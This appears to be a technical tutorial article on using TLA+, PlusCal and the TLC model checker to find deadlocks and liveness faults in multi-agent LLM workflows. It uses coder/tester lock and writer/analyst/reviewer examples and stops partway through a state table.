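# Model checking LLM agent workflows for deadlock and liveness with TLA+ and TLC

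## Agent workflows as concurrent systems, and what TLC does with them

Model checking is an automatic method for finding faults in a system's design. An engineer writes down the rules by which the system may change and the conditions it must meet. A program then goes through every situation the rules can produce, looking for one that breaks a condition. TLA+, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1999, is a language for writing such rules, and TLC is the program that searches. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied both to groups of software agents that run on large language models (LLMs).

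An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and what has happened so far, decides on an action, carries it out with a tool such as a file editor, and reads the result. Many products now run several agents at once on the same job. The agent workflow defines who does what, who sends messages to whom, and which resources the agents share.

Suppose a coder agent and a tester agent share a code repository and a test server, each with a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. To try out a change, the coder locks the repository and then the server. The tester locks the server first, so that a machine is ready before it fetches the code, and then the repository. An agent that holds both locks does its work and then releases them together. Both sets of instructions are sensible, but if each agent takes its first lock before the other takes its second, each waits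 for the lock the other holds, and neither can ever proceed. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM writes coordination protocols and TLC checks them. It reports the same circular wait between a developer agent and a build runner.

Programmers know this trouble from distributed systems, in which several computers work on a common task and communicate by messages. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) list four properties that LLM teams share with these systems: each agent sees only its own context, agents coordinate through messages, several act at the same time, and any of them may stall or make mistakes. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect, because agents exchange natural language instead of fixed formats, and a faulty agent may give a plausible wrong answer where a computer would have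 crashed. Still, when they had teams of up to five agents divide twenty programming subtasks, problems familiar from distributed systems appeared, including conflicts over shared files and delays caused by slow teammates.

Language models also lengthen the window for concurrency errors. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, points out that an agent reads shared data, generates text for seconds or minutes, and only then acts on what it read. Database theory assumes that this interval is bounded and that a lock or snapshot protects the data throughout. An agent usually has neither protection, and other agents keep working while it generates text.

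Ordinary testing handles this badly. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such agents in about 5.6 trillion. Each test run covers only one order, and probably a similar one each time, because timing in a test environment varies little. If the tester agent always starts after the coder has finished, every test passes. Xia and colleagues note more generally that a protocol may succeed in every observed run and still stall under an untested order.

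Model checking avoids trying every order of steps because many orders lead to the same state. An agent with ten steps has eleven positions, counting the start, so three such agents have at most 1,331 combined positions if nothing else varies. The checker needs to visit each combination only once.

### States, behaviours and properties

A *state* is the values of all variables at one moment. In the example, it records how far each agent has got and which agent holds each lock. A *step* is a pair of successive states, such as those before and after the tester takes the server. A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states that the rules allow. By convention, a finished run repeats its last state for ever, so a run in which both agents finish their work and stop is also a behaviour.

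An *invariant* is a condition on single states that holds in every state the system can reach. For example, the coder and the tester never hold the server at the same time. A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens. It may concern more than one state, as in "once all agents have stopped, none starts again", but most of the safety properties that engineers check are invariants. A finite run can refute a safety property, so the log of one bad run, up to the forbidden event, is enough to show that the property fails.

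A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the tester getting the repository lock. No log, however long, can show a violation, because a tester that has waited for an hour might get the lock in the next second. The only counterexample is an infinite behaviour in which the tester waits for ever.

*Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) works through a problem that also arises in agent orchestrators. Several nodes do work and send each other tasks, and the system has to detect when everything has stopped. The safety property is that the system never reports termination while a node is active or a message is pending. The liveness property is that the system eventually reports termination once all work has ended. The liveness property is needed because a detector that never reports anything would satisfy the safety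 property.

LLM agents can have the same problem. In the dining philosophers puzzle, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested LLM agents on this puzzle in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. At a table of five, Mistral-Small 24B earned a mean reward of 0.827 even though no philosopher ate. The reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock, which the agents could earn without eating.

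### Writing the rules in TLA+ and PlusCal

A *specification* is the formal description of the steps a workflow may take. In TLA+ it rests on two formulas. `Init` describes the states in which the system may start. `Next`, the next-state relation, describes the steps it may take, and it is usually a long "or": the coder takes the repository, or the coder takes the server, or the tester takes the server, and so on. Each alternative relates the old values of the variables to the new ones, which carry a prime. For the coder taking the server, it might look like this:

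```
CoderTakesServer ==
    /\ pc["coder"] = "needServer"
    /\ holder["server"] = "nobody"
    /\ holder' = [holder EXCEPT !["server"] = "coder"]
    /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT !["coder"] = "runTests"]
```

The sign `/\` means "and". The variable `pc`, short for program counter, records each agent's position. The two lines without primes allow the step only when the coder has reached the point where it needs the server and no agent holds it. The two lines with primes give the variables' values after the step.

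The full specification has the form `Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ L`. `[]` means "always", so `[][Next]_vars` requires every step to either be one that `Next` permits or leave all the variables unchanged. `L` contains fairness assumptions, which exclude behaviours where an agent that could take a step never does. Safety checking does not need these assumptions.

In some states `Next` permits several steps and does not specify which one occurs. This suits language models well, because nobody can write a rule that predicts whether a reviewing agent will approve a draft. The specification therefore permits both approval and rejection, and TLC explores what follows from each.

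Long formulas of this kind are tedious to write, and Lamport later designed PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary pseudocode that a translator turns into TLA+. The same step in PlusCal is shorter:

```
needServer:
    await holder["server"] = "nobody";
    holder["server"] := "coder";
runTests:
    ...
```

PlusCal lets the user write an agent's steps in order, with loops, conditions and an `either/or` for open choices. Labels such as `needServer` mark where one indivisible step ends and the next begins. In *TLC Model Checking spec for safety checking* (2019), a PlusCal description of TLC's own search, the translator turns five labels into five TLA+ actions, each with a list of the variables it leaves unchanged, and adds `pc` to keep the actions in sequence. It also adds a do-nothing step for a finished program. Without that step, TLC would report the normal end of a run as a deadlock, a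 state from which no next step is possible.

### How TLC searches

*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes TLC's search algorithm, which uses two data structures. A queue holds the states whose successors TLC has yet to examine, and a set called `seen` records every state TLC has found. To save space, `seen` stores only a fingerprint of each state, a 64-bit checksum that is almost certainly different for each state, along with a pointer to the state's predecessor.

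1. Generate every state that satisfies `Init`, check the invariants on each, and put it in the queue and its fingerprint in `seen`.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and compute every next state that `Next` allows. If there is none, report a deadlock.
3. Look up each of these next states in `seen`. If it is new, check the invariants on it, add its fingerprint and pointer to `seen`, and put the state at the back of the queue.
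4. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty or TLC has found an error.

The search for the coder and the tester is small enough to follow by hand. Each state is a pair of numbers giving the coder's position and then the tester's, where 0 means holding nothing, 1 holding one lock, 2 holding both and 3 finished. TLC starts at (0,0), which leads to (1,0) and (0,1). From (1,0) it finds (2,0) and (1,1). From (0,1) it finds (1,1) again, which it skips, and (0,2). It then explores (2,0), which leads to (3,0). The next state in the queue is (1,1), where the coder needs the server and the tester needs the repository, so no action in `Next` is possible. TLC stops and prints a two-step counterexample, from (0,0) through (1,0) to (1,1). By then it has found seven of the thirteen reachable states. If the tester also takes the repository first, (1,1) can no longer be reached, and TLC explores the remaining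 twelve states and reports no error.

To print a counterexample, TLC follows the pointers back to an initial state and then reruns the search along that path, because the variables' values can't be recovered from fingerprints alone. TLC's ring-by-ring exploration is called breadth-first search. As the TLA+ documentation explains, it reaches every state by a shortest path, so the trace is as short as possible and much easier to read. Yu and colleagues guarantee the shortest trace only when TLC runs on a single worker thread. Xia and colleagues used twelve, so the traces they describe as minimal may be a few steps longer than necessary.

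The 1999 version of TLC checked only safety. Current versions also check liveness by looking for a loop in the state graph that the system could repeat forever. For liveness, the default search may not produce the shortest trace, according to the TLA+ documentation's *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*. Safety and liveness checks both finish only if the number of reachable states is finite, so the user fixes the number of agents and limits the length of message queues. Memory is the practical constraint. When `seen` outgrows it, TLC continues on disk and slows down sharply, according to *TLC Model Checker*, a guide to the program's internals.

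### How common the failures are

Whether model checking is worth the effort depends partly on how often agents block one another in practice, and there are no good figures for this. Most discussions start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues derived in 2025 from more than 200 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. It groups fourteen failure modes into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes their shares of the failures as 41.77% for specification issues, 36.94% for misalignment between agents, and 21.30% for problems with task verification.

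Xia and colleagues cite MAST in support of their project. They read it as identifying gaps in specification and orchestration as the dominant cause of failure, and they mention missed handshakes and premature termination, which a deadlock check can catch. Khan finds concurrency failures largely absent from the same taxonomy. MAST documents agents that repeat steps or whose actions do not match their reasoning. Khan attributes the absence to current benchmarks, which do not make agents compete for shared data, so such failures have little chance to occur.

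Khan's account of what MAST contains is the more accurate one, since none of the three categories is about timing or locks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes the taxonomy as focused on ambiguous prompts, badly specified roles and inadequate verification, and TLC cannot detect an ambiguous prompt. Misalignment can also arise between agents that take strict turns. The two largest categories together account for 79% of failures, but it does not follow that a model checker could address all of those. Xia and colleagues limit their claim to the subset that can be expressed as coordination safety properties.

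Khan's explanation of the gap is harder to test, though benchmarks that provoke contention offer some support. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, had five models, all since superseded, play the dining philosophers at a table of five. When the agents acted simultaneously, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random moves. When Gemini's agents held three rounds of discussion before each move, none of twenty episodes deadlocked. The model had not changed, which suggests that the workflow is the right thing to examine. *DPBench* defines deadlock more loosely than TLC does, including episodes that ran out of time and positions from which a philosopher could still have put a fork down. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) agrees with Khan about the benchmarks. It measures how often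 agents overwrite one another's files and describes the lack of such measures elsewhere as a systematic gap.

These experiments do not show how often working systems fail in these ways. The dining philosophers puzzle is designed to deadlock. In Khan's pilot, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions depending on the workload, and Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those results. The failures do happen in deployed software, but nobody has measured how often. Khan reproduced a fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one write erases another without any error message. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

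### Which workflows need checking

Without a base rate, the structure of a workflow is the best guide to how likely it is to deadlock. The clearest warning sign is shared resources that only one agent can use at a time, such as locked files, a test server, or a browser session. A single such resource does little harm if its holder always releases it. With two or more, agents can deadlock if they acquire them in different orders, as the coder and the tester do.

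Two-way handshakes, in which an agent sends a request and waits for the answer, carry a similar risk because the other agent may itself be waiting or may already have exited. Retry loops make this more likely because they change the number of messages that agents send. Xia and colleagues describe a workflow in which seven agents write a survey paper. A data analyst serves each researcher once and exits. The reviewer then sends one researcher back to revise, and the researcher asks for new figures, but no agent is left to supply them. The reviewer waits for the revision and the editor waits for the reviewer, even though every agent has followed its instructions.

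Other workflows avoid most of these problems by construction. In an acyclic pipeline, each agent waits only for agents that come before it. The earliest unfinished agent already has all its inputs and can proceed, so a circular wait cannot form. This holds if the agents share no locks and each one hands over its result. An agent that hangs will still hold up everything after it, but a timeout can detect that without a search through interleavings. A central scheduler that assigns the work has much the same effect. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that it can ensure that only one agent updates a shared resource at a time, but that one slow agent may then delay the whole team.

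Giving each agent its own copy of the data also removes the waiting. Coding agents that work in separate copies of a repository have nothing to lock, and their conflicts appear when someone merges the results. TLC has little to find if one process merges the changes one at a time. But if that process can send work back to the agents and wait for a new version, the workflow is worth checking because it now has a handshake and a retry loop.

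## Translating a workflow into PlusCal

Three agents produce a survey article. The writer asks an analyst for figures, works them into a draft and sends the draft to a reviewer. The reviewer either accepts the draft and stops, or asks for a revision and waits for it. To revise, the writer starts again with a new request for figures. The analyst serves one request and stops, because its instructions mention only one. This example simplifies the seven-agent survey workflow that Xia and colleagues describe, but keeps the two-way handshake and the retry loop.

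Before TLC can search this workflow, someone has to restate it in PlusCal, and most of the work lies in deciding what to leave out. The specification has to record who is waiting for whom. It does not need the text of the draft. Each element of a workflow has a usual counterpart:

| In the workflow | In PlusCal |
|---|---|
| Agent | Process, with its own position in `pc` |
| Message channel | Queue, first in, first out |
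| Tool or file that only one agent may use at a time | Lock: a variable that names the holder |
| Pool of interchangeable units, such as build servers | Counter of the free units |
| Decision by the LLM | `either/or` choice |
| Content of a message | Short label, such as "revise" |

Lamport (2017), in *A PlusCal User's Manual*, describes running several processes together as repeatedly choosing any process whose next step is possible and executing that step. This rule doesn't constrain speed, so one agent modeled as a process may take a hundred steps while another takes none. Whatever an agent does on its own, such as reading or drafting, can stay out of the specification. Lamport (2009), in *The PlusCal Algorithm Language*, represents a whole section of a program by `skip`, a statement that does nothing, and notes that it stands for activity of any kind and length that doesn't change the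 algorithm's variables. An LLM call can usually be represented this way, even if it takes ten minutes.

**Channels.** PlusCal has no statement for sending or receiving a message. Lamport left it out because algorithms differ too much in their assumptions about delivery. A message may go to one recipient or to all, and it may arrive out of order, twice or never. The user defines these assumptions in two short macros, named pieces of code that the translator copies in wherever they are used. To model lost messages, Lamport adds a separate process that may delete any message from a queue at any time.

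Some frameworks instead use "channel" to mean a named slot of shared data. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes workflow graphs with such channels, each with a function that merges simultaneous writes. In PlusCal, the slot is an ordinary variable, and the merging function goes on the right-hand side of the assignment.

**Locks and counters.** An agent that wants a lock waits until nobody holds it and then enters its own name. An agent that wants a unit from a pool waits until at least one is free:

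```
macro acquire(lock, agent) begin
    await holder[lock] = "nobody";
    holder[lock] := agent;
end macro;

macro take(free) begin
    await free > 0;
    free := free - 1;
end macro;
```

The specification labels every request "request" and omits which figures the writer wants, so it treats all requests alike. If the real analyst might refuse some of them, the refusal needs its own branch in an `either/or`, because TLC cannot infer it from the rest of the specification.

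### The survey workflow written out

With these counterparts, the whole workflow fits on a page:

```
---- MODULE Survey ----
EXTENDS Sequences

(* --algorithm Survey
variables
    requests = <<>>;    \* writer to analyst
    figures  = <<>>;    \* analyst to writer
    drafts   = <<>>;    \* writer to reviewer
    verdicts = <<>>;    \* reviewer to writer

macro send(queue, msg) begin
    queue := Append(queue, msg);
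end macro;

macro receive(queue, msg) begin
    await queue /= <<>> /\ Head(queue) = msg;
    queue := Tail(queue);
end macro;

fair process writer = "writer"
begin
askFigures:
    send(requests, "request");
getFigures:
    receive(figures, "figures");
sendDraft:
    send(drafts, "draft");
getVerdict:
    either
        receive(verdicts, "accept");
    or
        receive(verdicts, "revise");
        goto askFigures;
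    end either;
end process;

fair process analyst = "analyst"
begin
serve:
    receive(requests, "request");
    send(figures, "figures");
end process;

fair process reviewer = "reviewer"
begin
review:
    receive(drafts, "draft");
    either
        send(verdicts, "accept");
    or
        send(verdicts, "revise");
        goto review;
    end either;
end process;

end algorithm; *)
====
```

`<<>>` is the empty sequence. `Append` adds a message to the back of a queue, `Head` returns the message at the front, and `Tail` returns the rest of the queue. Sending always succeeds, but receiving blocks until the expected message is at the front. `fair` adds an assumption that matters only for liveness. A process that reaches the end of its code goes to the label `Done`, which the translator adds.

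An `either` statement can execute any clause whose conditions hold at that moment, and it blocks only if no clause can run. The reviewer's `either` can always send "accept" or "revise", but the writer's `either` can run only the clause that matches the message at the front of the queue.

In TLA+, the reviewer's single label becomes an action equivalent to this:

```
review ==
    /\ pc["reviewer"] = "review"
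    /\ drafts /= <<>> /\ Head(drafts) = "draft"
    /\ drafts' = Tail(drafts)
    /\ \/ /\ verdicts' = Append(verdicts, "accept")
          /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT !["reviewer"] = "Done"]
       \/ /\ verdicts' = Append(verdicts, "revise")
          /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT !["reviewer"] = "review"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<requests, figures>>
```

The sign `\/` means "or". The LLM's judgement of the draft has become a disjunction with two branches.

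### Labels decide what can happen in between

A process runs the code from one label to the next as a single step, during which no other process can act. If an `await` anywhere in the step is false, none of the step happens. The analyst's code has only one label, so it receives the request and sends the figures in the same step. The model therefore has no state in which the request has left the queue but the figures have not arrived.

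A real analyst would spend minutes between the two. The simplification is harmless here because no other agent reads the `requests` queue. Anything another agent does while the analyst is working could also have happened just before the analyst picked up the request.

For the coder and the tester, who need the same two locks in opposite orders, the same simplification would hide the fault. Suppose the author of the specification gives the coder one label for both locks:

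```
takeBoth:
    await holder["repo"] = "nobody" /\ holder["server"] = "nobody";
    holder["repo"] := "coder" || holder["server"] := "coder";
```

The `||` joins two assignments into one, since PlusCal forbids assigning to the same variable twice within a step. The coder now holds either both locks or neither, so the two agents can no longer each hold one lock while waiting for the other. TLC reports no error, even though the tester's code has not changed. That result is correct if the lock service grants both locks at once. If the coder requests them one after the other, TLC has checked a safer workflow than the one that will run.

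Shared files raise a similar problem. A tutorial on Lamport's website, *2-Process Algorithm*, has two processes that each add 1 to a variable `x`. It then splits each addition into a read of `x` and a write of the new value, and calls this "refining the grain of atomicity". In the split version, both processes can read 0 and then write 1, so one addition is lost. Two LLM agents editing the same file can lose an edit in the same way, and the long gap that Khan describes between an agent's read and its write makes this more likely. If a specification puts the read and the write under one label, TLC cannot find the lost edit, whatever properties it checks.

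Each added label multiplies the number of states, and a label inside an operation that is really indivisible can make TLC report errors that can't occur in the real workflow. A label belongs wherever another agent could act and change the outcome, such as between taking two locks or between reading shared data and writing it back. *Writing Specifications*, a PlusCal tutorial, gives the example of putting a request and its response under separate labels, so that time passes between them and other processes can act.

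Leaving the labels to the translator is also unwise. Lamport explains that if the author writes none, the translator can add as few as the rules of the language allow, which keeps the number of steps small and the check fast. That does no harm in a program with a single process, but for concurrent agents fewer steps also mean fewer of the interleavings that TLC is run to check.

Labels inside an `either` cause a less obvious error. Suppose the writer's last step looked like this:

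```
getVerdict:
    either
        waitAccept: receive(verdicts, "accept");
    or
        waitRevise: receive(verdicts, "revise");
                    goto askFigures;
    end either;
```

Entering a branch is now a separate step, which the writer can take before any verdict arrives. TLC therefore explores a run in which the writer commits to waiting for "accept", the reviewer sends "revise", and the writer waits forever. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in seven of the failed checks of their LLM-written protocols, and fixed it by moving both receives up to the label of the `either`, as in the full listing above. The deadlock can also occur in the software itself if an agent has to name in advance the message or channel it will wait on. If the agent takes whatever message comes next, the deadlock existed only in the specification.

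### What an either/or choice covers

Suppose the reviewer asks for a revision once in fifty drafts. A team that tests the workflow by running it needs 35 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one revision request, and 149 for a 95% chance. TLC examines both revision and acceptance in the same search, combining each with everything the other agents might be doing at the time. Xia and colleagues point out that it makes no difference if a particular LLM would choose one branch almost every time.

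The result also doesn't depend on which LLM acts as the reviewer, so the team doesn't have to estimate how often a model asks for revisions, an estimate that would be out of date with the next release. If the team switches to a stricter model, the old check still holds, provided that the new model gives one of the two listed answers and otherwise follows the same steps.

Because TLC ignores probability, it explores absurd answers as well as likely ones. The reviewer in the listing may ask for a thousand revisions of a perfect draft. If a workflow has two reviewers who read the same text, TLC explores runs where they disagree as well as runs where they agree. Some counterexamples will therefore describe runs that no real LLM would produce, and someone has to read each one and decide whether it is plausible.

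An extra condition, such as a maximum of three revisions, can rule out such runs, but whether it is legitimate depends on what enforces the limit. If the orchestration code counts the rounds and accepts the draft after the third, the counter belongs in the specification. If the limit is only a sentence in the reviewer's prompt, the reviewer may exceed it, so adding the condition would assume part of what the check is supposed to establish.

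The more serious gap is that TLC explores only the branches written in the `either/or`. A real reviewer might reply "accept, once the second figure is corrected", ask which journal the article is for, or return nothing because the call failed. The listing has no branch for any of these, so TLC does not check them.

Ordinary code between the LLM and the channel closes this gap. If a parser turns every possible reply into "accept" or "revise", with "revise" as the default for anything unclear, the two branches cover everything the reviewer can send. If the parser can also fail, the specification needs a third branch for the failure and whatever the software does next. If a call might never return, the specification also needs a branch in which the reviewer stops without sending a verdict. The parser may still misread a reply and classify a conditional acceptance as "accept". TLC treats that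 run like any other acceptance because the specification doesn't represent the drafts or their quality.

### TraceFix: topology first, steps second

Someone who writes all this by hand can easily misspell a channel's name or let two agents use the same channel in opposite directions. TraceFix, which Xia and colleagues at Rutgers University published in May 2026, has an LLM write the specification in two stages so that a simple program can catch such mistakes before TLC starts.

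The first stage produces a topology: a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, that lists the agents, the shared resources and the channels. It contains nothing about the order of steps. For the survey workflow it would read:

```
{
  "agents": [{"id": "writer"}, {"id": "analyst"}, {"id": "reviewer"}],
  "resources": [],
  "channels": [
    {"id": "requests", "from": "writer",   "to": "analyst",
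     "labels": ["request"]},
    {"id": "figures",  "from": "analyst",  "to": "writer",
     "labels": ["figures"]},
    {"id": "drafts",   "from": "writer",   "to": "reviewer",
     "labels": ["draft"]},
    {"id": "verdicts", "from": "reviewer", "to": "writer",
     "labels": ["accept", "revise"]}
  ]
}
```

A resource is either a lock or a counter, and a counter must declare a non-negative starting value. One of the benchmark tasks, a drug discovery workflow, has four locks for laboratory equipment and a counter for biological samples that starts at eight. The validator rejects a topology if a channel begins or ends at an undeclared agent, if two channels or two resources share a name, or if two channels run from the same sender to the same receiver. Different kinds of message from one agent to another must therefore share a channel and carry different labels.

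In the second stage, TraceFix generates a PlusCal scaffold from the topology, and the LLM fills in each agent's steps using macros for sending, receiving, acquiring and releasing. The standard translator then converts the PlusCal to TLA+ for TLC to check. When TLC finds an error, the LLM changes the steps and leaves the topology alone. Xia and colleagues say this separates who may coordinate from how they do so, and they later use the topology file to restrict what the running agents can do.

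A valid topology is little evidence that the workflow will finish. The file above is correct whether the analyst serves one request or a hundred, because the analyst's steps determine how many it serves.

TLC then checks the following properties:

- **Deadlock freedom.** The agents never reach a state in which no step is possible, unless all of them have finished.
- **Mutual exclusion.** Two agents never hold the same lock at once.
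- **No orphan locks.** When all agents have finished, no lock still has a holder.
- **Drained channels.** When all agents have finished, every queue is empty.
- **Types and queue lengths.** Every variable keeps a value of the right kind, and no queue grows beyond a fixed length, by default three messages.

Lamport states mutual exclusion in terms of `pc`: no two processes are in the protected part of their code at the same time. This invariant fails if an agent starts to use the server without acquiring its lock. An invariant about the variable `holder` alone would not catch that error if `holder` can contain only one name per lock, because no state could show two holders whatever the agents did.

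The check for drained channels finds mistakes that a deadlock check misses. A sender does not wait for its message to be read, so all the agents can finish normally while a late request sits in a queue that nobody will look at again. For the survey workflow the property takes a few lines:

```
AllDone == \A a \in {"writer", "analyst", "reviewer"} : pc[a] = "Done"

Drained == AllDone =>
    /\ requests = <<>>
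    /\ figures  = <<>>
    /\ drafts   = <<>>
    /\ verdicts = <<>>
```

`\A` means "for all" and `=>` means "implies". The definitions go below the translation because they use `pc`, which the translator creates.

These are all safety properties. None of them requires that the article eventually be accepted, so a reviewer can request revisions forever without violating any of them, as long as the other agents keep responding.

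### Checking the workflow graph directly

Many workflows are already machine-readable, because frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI have the developer define them as graphs. Each node is an LLM call, a tool call or a decision, and the edges show what may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks and checks it without a hand-written model. The paper estimates that writing a model by hand for an eight-node email workflow would take about 60 lines of Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN.

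Agentproof runs six structural checks, including whether every exit is reachable, whether every reachable node has a route to an exit, and whether any node has no way onward. In the email workflow, the developer forgot to connect the drafting node to the sending node, so normal-priority emails stopped at the drafting node without an error message. Ordinary graph searches find faults like this in about a tenth of a second, even in workflows with 5,000 nodes.

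It also checks rules about order, such as "after an email draft comes a human review". It turns each rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how far the rule has progressed, and then searches all combinations of a graph node and an automaton state. The rules use the temporal operator for "eventually", but here it means that the review must come before the next draft. This makes the rule a safety property, so a run that drafts a single email and ends without a review does not break it.

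Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, partly to contain known mistakes. Five had structural defects, which helps in evaluating the tool but can't show how common such defects are. In one workflow, the search found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed. The search treats every conditional edge as one the workflow might take, as an `either/or` does, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

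The survey workflow would pass a graph check because every node has a route to the exit. The writer leads to the analyst, back to the writer and on to the reviewer, and from there to the exit or another round. But when TLC checks the PlusCal version, it finds that the second request for figures gets no answer. The results differ because Agentproof treats a run as a path through the graph, with one position at a time. The graph does not record that the analyst has stopped. It also has no locks or queues, so it can't represent two agents that each hold what the other needs.

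The graph check gives the right answer for many frameworks. If a central engine makes a new call to the analyst each time the path reaches its node, the analyst is always available to respond. The PlusCal version describes agents that run independently and decide for themselves when to stop. A team therefore has to know which kind of system it has before choosing a tool.

AgentVerify, another framework from 2026, is closer to PlusCal in how it handles the LLM. It represents the orchestration code as a state machine and treats the LLM inside it as a nondeterministic oracle, a component that may return any of its possible answers. PlusCal expresses the same idea with `either/or`. AgentVerify's requirements are temporal logic formulas, for example that a person must approve a high-risk tool call before it happens. It concentrates on the memory, tool calls and human approvals of an agent's loop,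 while the PlusCal version has several agents competing for locks. Its evaluation also relies on recorded runs, which contain only the order of steps that occurred. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and rated twelve, including AgentVerify, at high risk of bias.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents an approach that needs no search. The developer, or a planning LLM, writes a single description of the whole conversation, and a program derives each agent's instructions from it. Every message in the description has both a sender and a receiver, so each send has a matching receive, and the method guarantees freedom from deadlock by construction. Such a description could not produce an analyst that stops after one request while the writer keeps asking. The guarantee does not yet cover LLM calls that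 never return, which the paper leaves to future work.

### The workflow and the framework that runs it

The PlusCal listing describes one workflow and assumes that the underlying framework, the software that starts the agents, delivers their messages and grants their locks, behaves as documented. The specification models the framework only through the two macros and the rule that any process may take the next step. If the real message queue sometimes drops a message, TLC will not detect the problem, because `send` in the listing never drops one. Xavier and colleagues likewise state that Agentproof assumes the framework behaves as documented and will execute the extracted graph.

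The assumption that each write is one indivisible step can be wrong. Khan reproduced a fault in deer-flow in which one write silently erased another because of the way the application stored data. A specification of any workflow running on deer-flow would probably have represented each write as a single step and passed model checking despite the fault.

A team that wants to find such faults has to model the framework itself. The variables are the scheduler's list of tasks, the messages in transit and the saved checkpoints. Each agent becomes a process that may submit any request at any time. The termination detector that Konnov and colleagues specify is a model of this kind. The results of such a model apply to every workflow on the framework, so the effort is worthwhile for the framework's developers. But the model cannot reveal that one particular analyst stops too early, because that mistake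 is in the instructions of a single workflow.

Between these two lies the option of keeping the workflow as it is and making the macros less optimistic. Some message systems deliver a message again if the receiver crashes before confirming it. A small change to `receive` allows for that:

```
macro receive(queue, msg) begin
    await queue /= <<>> /\ Head(queue) = msg;
    either
        queue := Tail(queue);
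    or
        skip;    \* the message stays and may arrive again
    end either;
end macro;
```

In this version, the reviewer can receive the same draft twice, ask for a revision the first time and accept it the second. The writer reads "revise" first and begins another round, although the reviewer has already stopped.

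## Deadlock: what TLC reports and what it overlooks

In that run, the analyst has already stopped, so the writer's new request for figures goes unanswered and no agent can take another step. Even without a duplicate message, the workflow gets stuck in much the same way as soon as the reviewer asks for a revision. TLC reports a deadlock in both cases.

A *deadlock*, in TLC's sense, is a reachable state from which `Next` allows no step. TLA+ can express this condition with the `ENABLED` operator. Konnov and colleagues define `ENABLED A` as true in a state if some choice of values for the primed variables makes the action `A` true, meaning that an `A` step could start there. A deadlock is therefore a reachable state in which `ENABLED Next` is false. Agents, locks and circular waiting are not part of this definition.

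### Finished or stuck

By this definition, a workflow whose agents have all finished is also deadlocked. Clcanny (2023), in *About stuttering steps and deadlock in TLC*, asked why TLC reports an error for a counter that goes from 0 to 1 and then stops. TLC had printed "Error: Deadlock reached." and the states leading to the deadlock, because no action was enabled once the counter reached 1.

Lamport, in *Session 5 Termination*, describes termination as halting when we want the algorithm to halt, and deadlock as halting when we don't. What anyone wants is not part of the mathematics, so the specification has to mark the intended stops. The PlusCal translator does this with its do-nothing step for finished programs, which is one more alternative in `Next`. For the survey workflow, the lines follow the pattern in *PlusCalExample.tla*, a sample of the translator's output:

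```
Terminating == /\ \A self \in ProcSet: pc[self] = "Done"
               /\ UNCHANGED vars

Next == writer \/ analyst \/ reviewer \/ Terminating
```

`ProcSet` is the set of all processes, `vars` lists all the variables, and `writer` is the disjunction of the writer's four steps. Once every process is at `Done`, `Terminating` allows a step from that state back to itself, so TLC finds a next step and reports no deadlock. If any process is not at `Done`, `Terminating` is false and provides no next step.

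The formula can cause false alarms because it requires every process to be at `Done`. Suppose the analyst instead serves requests in an endless loop. When the reviewer accepts the draft, the writer and reviewer finish, but the analyst waits for a request that nobody will send. TLC reports a deadlock even though the article is done. The same problem occurs in any workflow with an agent that keeps waiting for requests, such as one that answers search queries for the others.

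TLC checks for deadlock by default, and the command-line flag `-deadlock`, despite its name, turns the check off. According to *TLC Model Checker*, the flag has the same effect as the line `CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE` in the configuration file, and TLC ignores the file's entry when the flag is present. A user who adds the flag thinking it turns the check on will get no deadlock report, even if the workflow deadlocks.

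Switching off the deadlock check is sometimes reasonable, because TLC normally halts at the first error and a known deadlock can hide other faults. Lamport's *Session 8 Mutual Exclusion* describes a protocol in which each of two processes raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, and then enters a protected section. If both raise their flags before either checks the other's, they deadlock. With the deadlock check off, TLC goes on to confirm that the two processes are never in the protected section together.

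For the analyst on call, a better solution is to replace the built-in check with an invariant that says which stops are acceptable:

```
StopsOnlyWhenFinished ==
    \/ ENABLED Next
    \/ (pc["writer"] = "Done" /\ pc["reviewer"] = "Done")
```

TLC then accepts a halt in which only the analyst is waiting, but still reports a halt in which the writer or the reviewer is stuck.

### The survey workflow, state by state

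The original listing, with an analyst that serves one request, has ten reachable states. No state has more than one message in transit, so a single column is enough for all four queues:

| State | Writer | Analyst | Reviewer | Message waiting | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | askFigures | serve | review | none | 2 |
| 2 | getFigures | serve | review | "request" | 3 |
| 3 | getFigures | Done | review | "figures" | 4 |
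| 4 | sendDraft | Done | review | none | 5 |
| 5 | getVerdict | Done | review | "draft" | 6 or 7 |
| 6 | getVerdict | Done | Done | "accept" | 8 |
| 7 | getVerdict | Done | review | "revise" | 9 |
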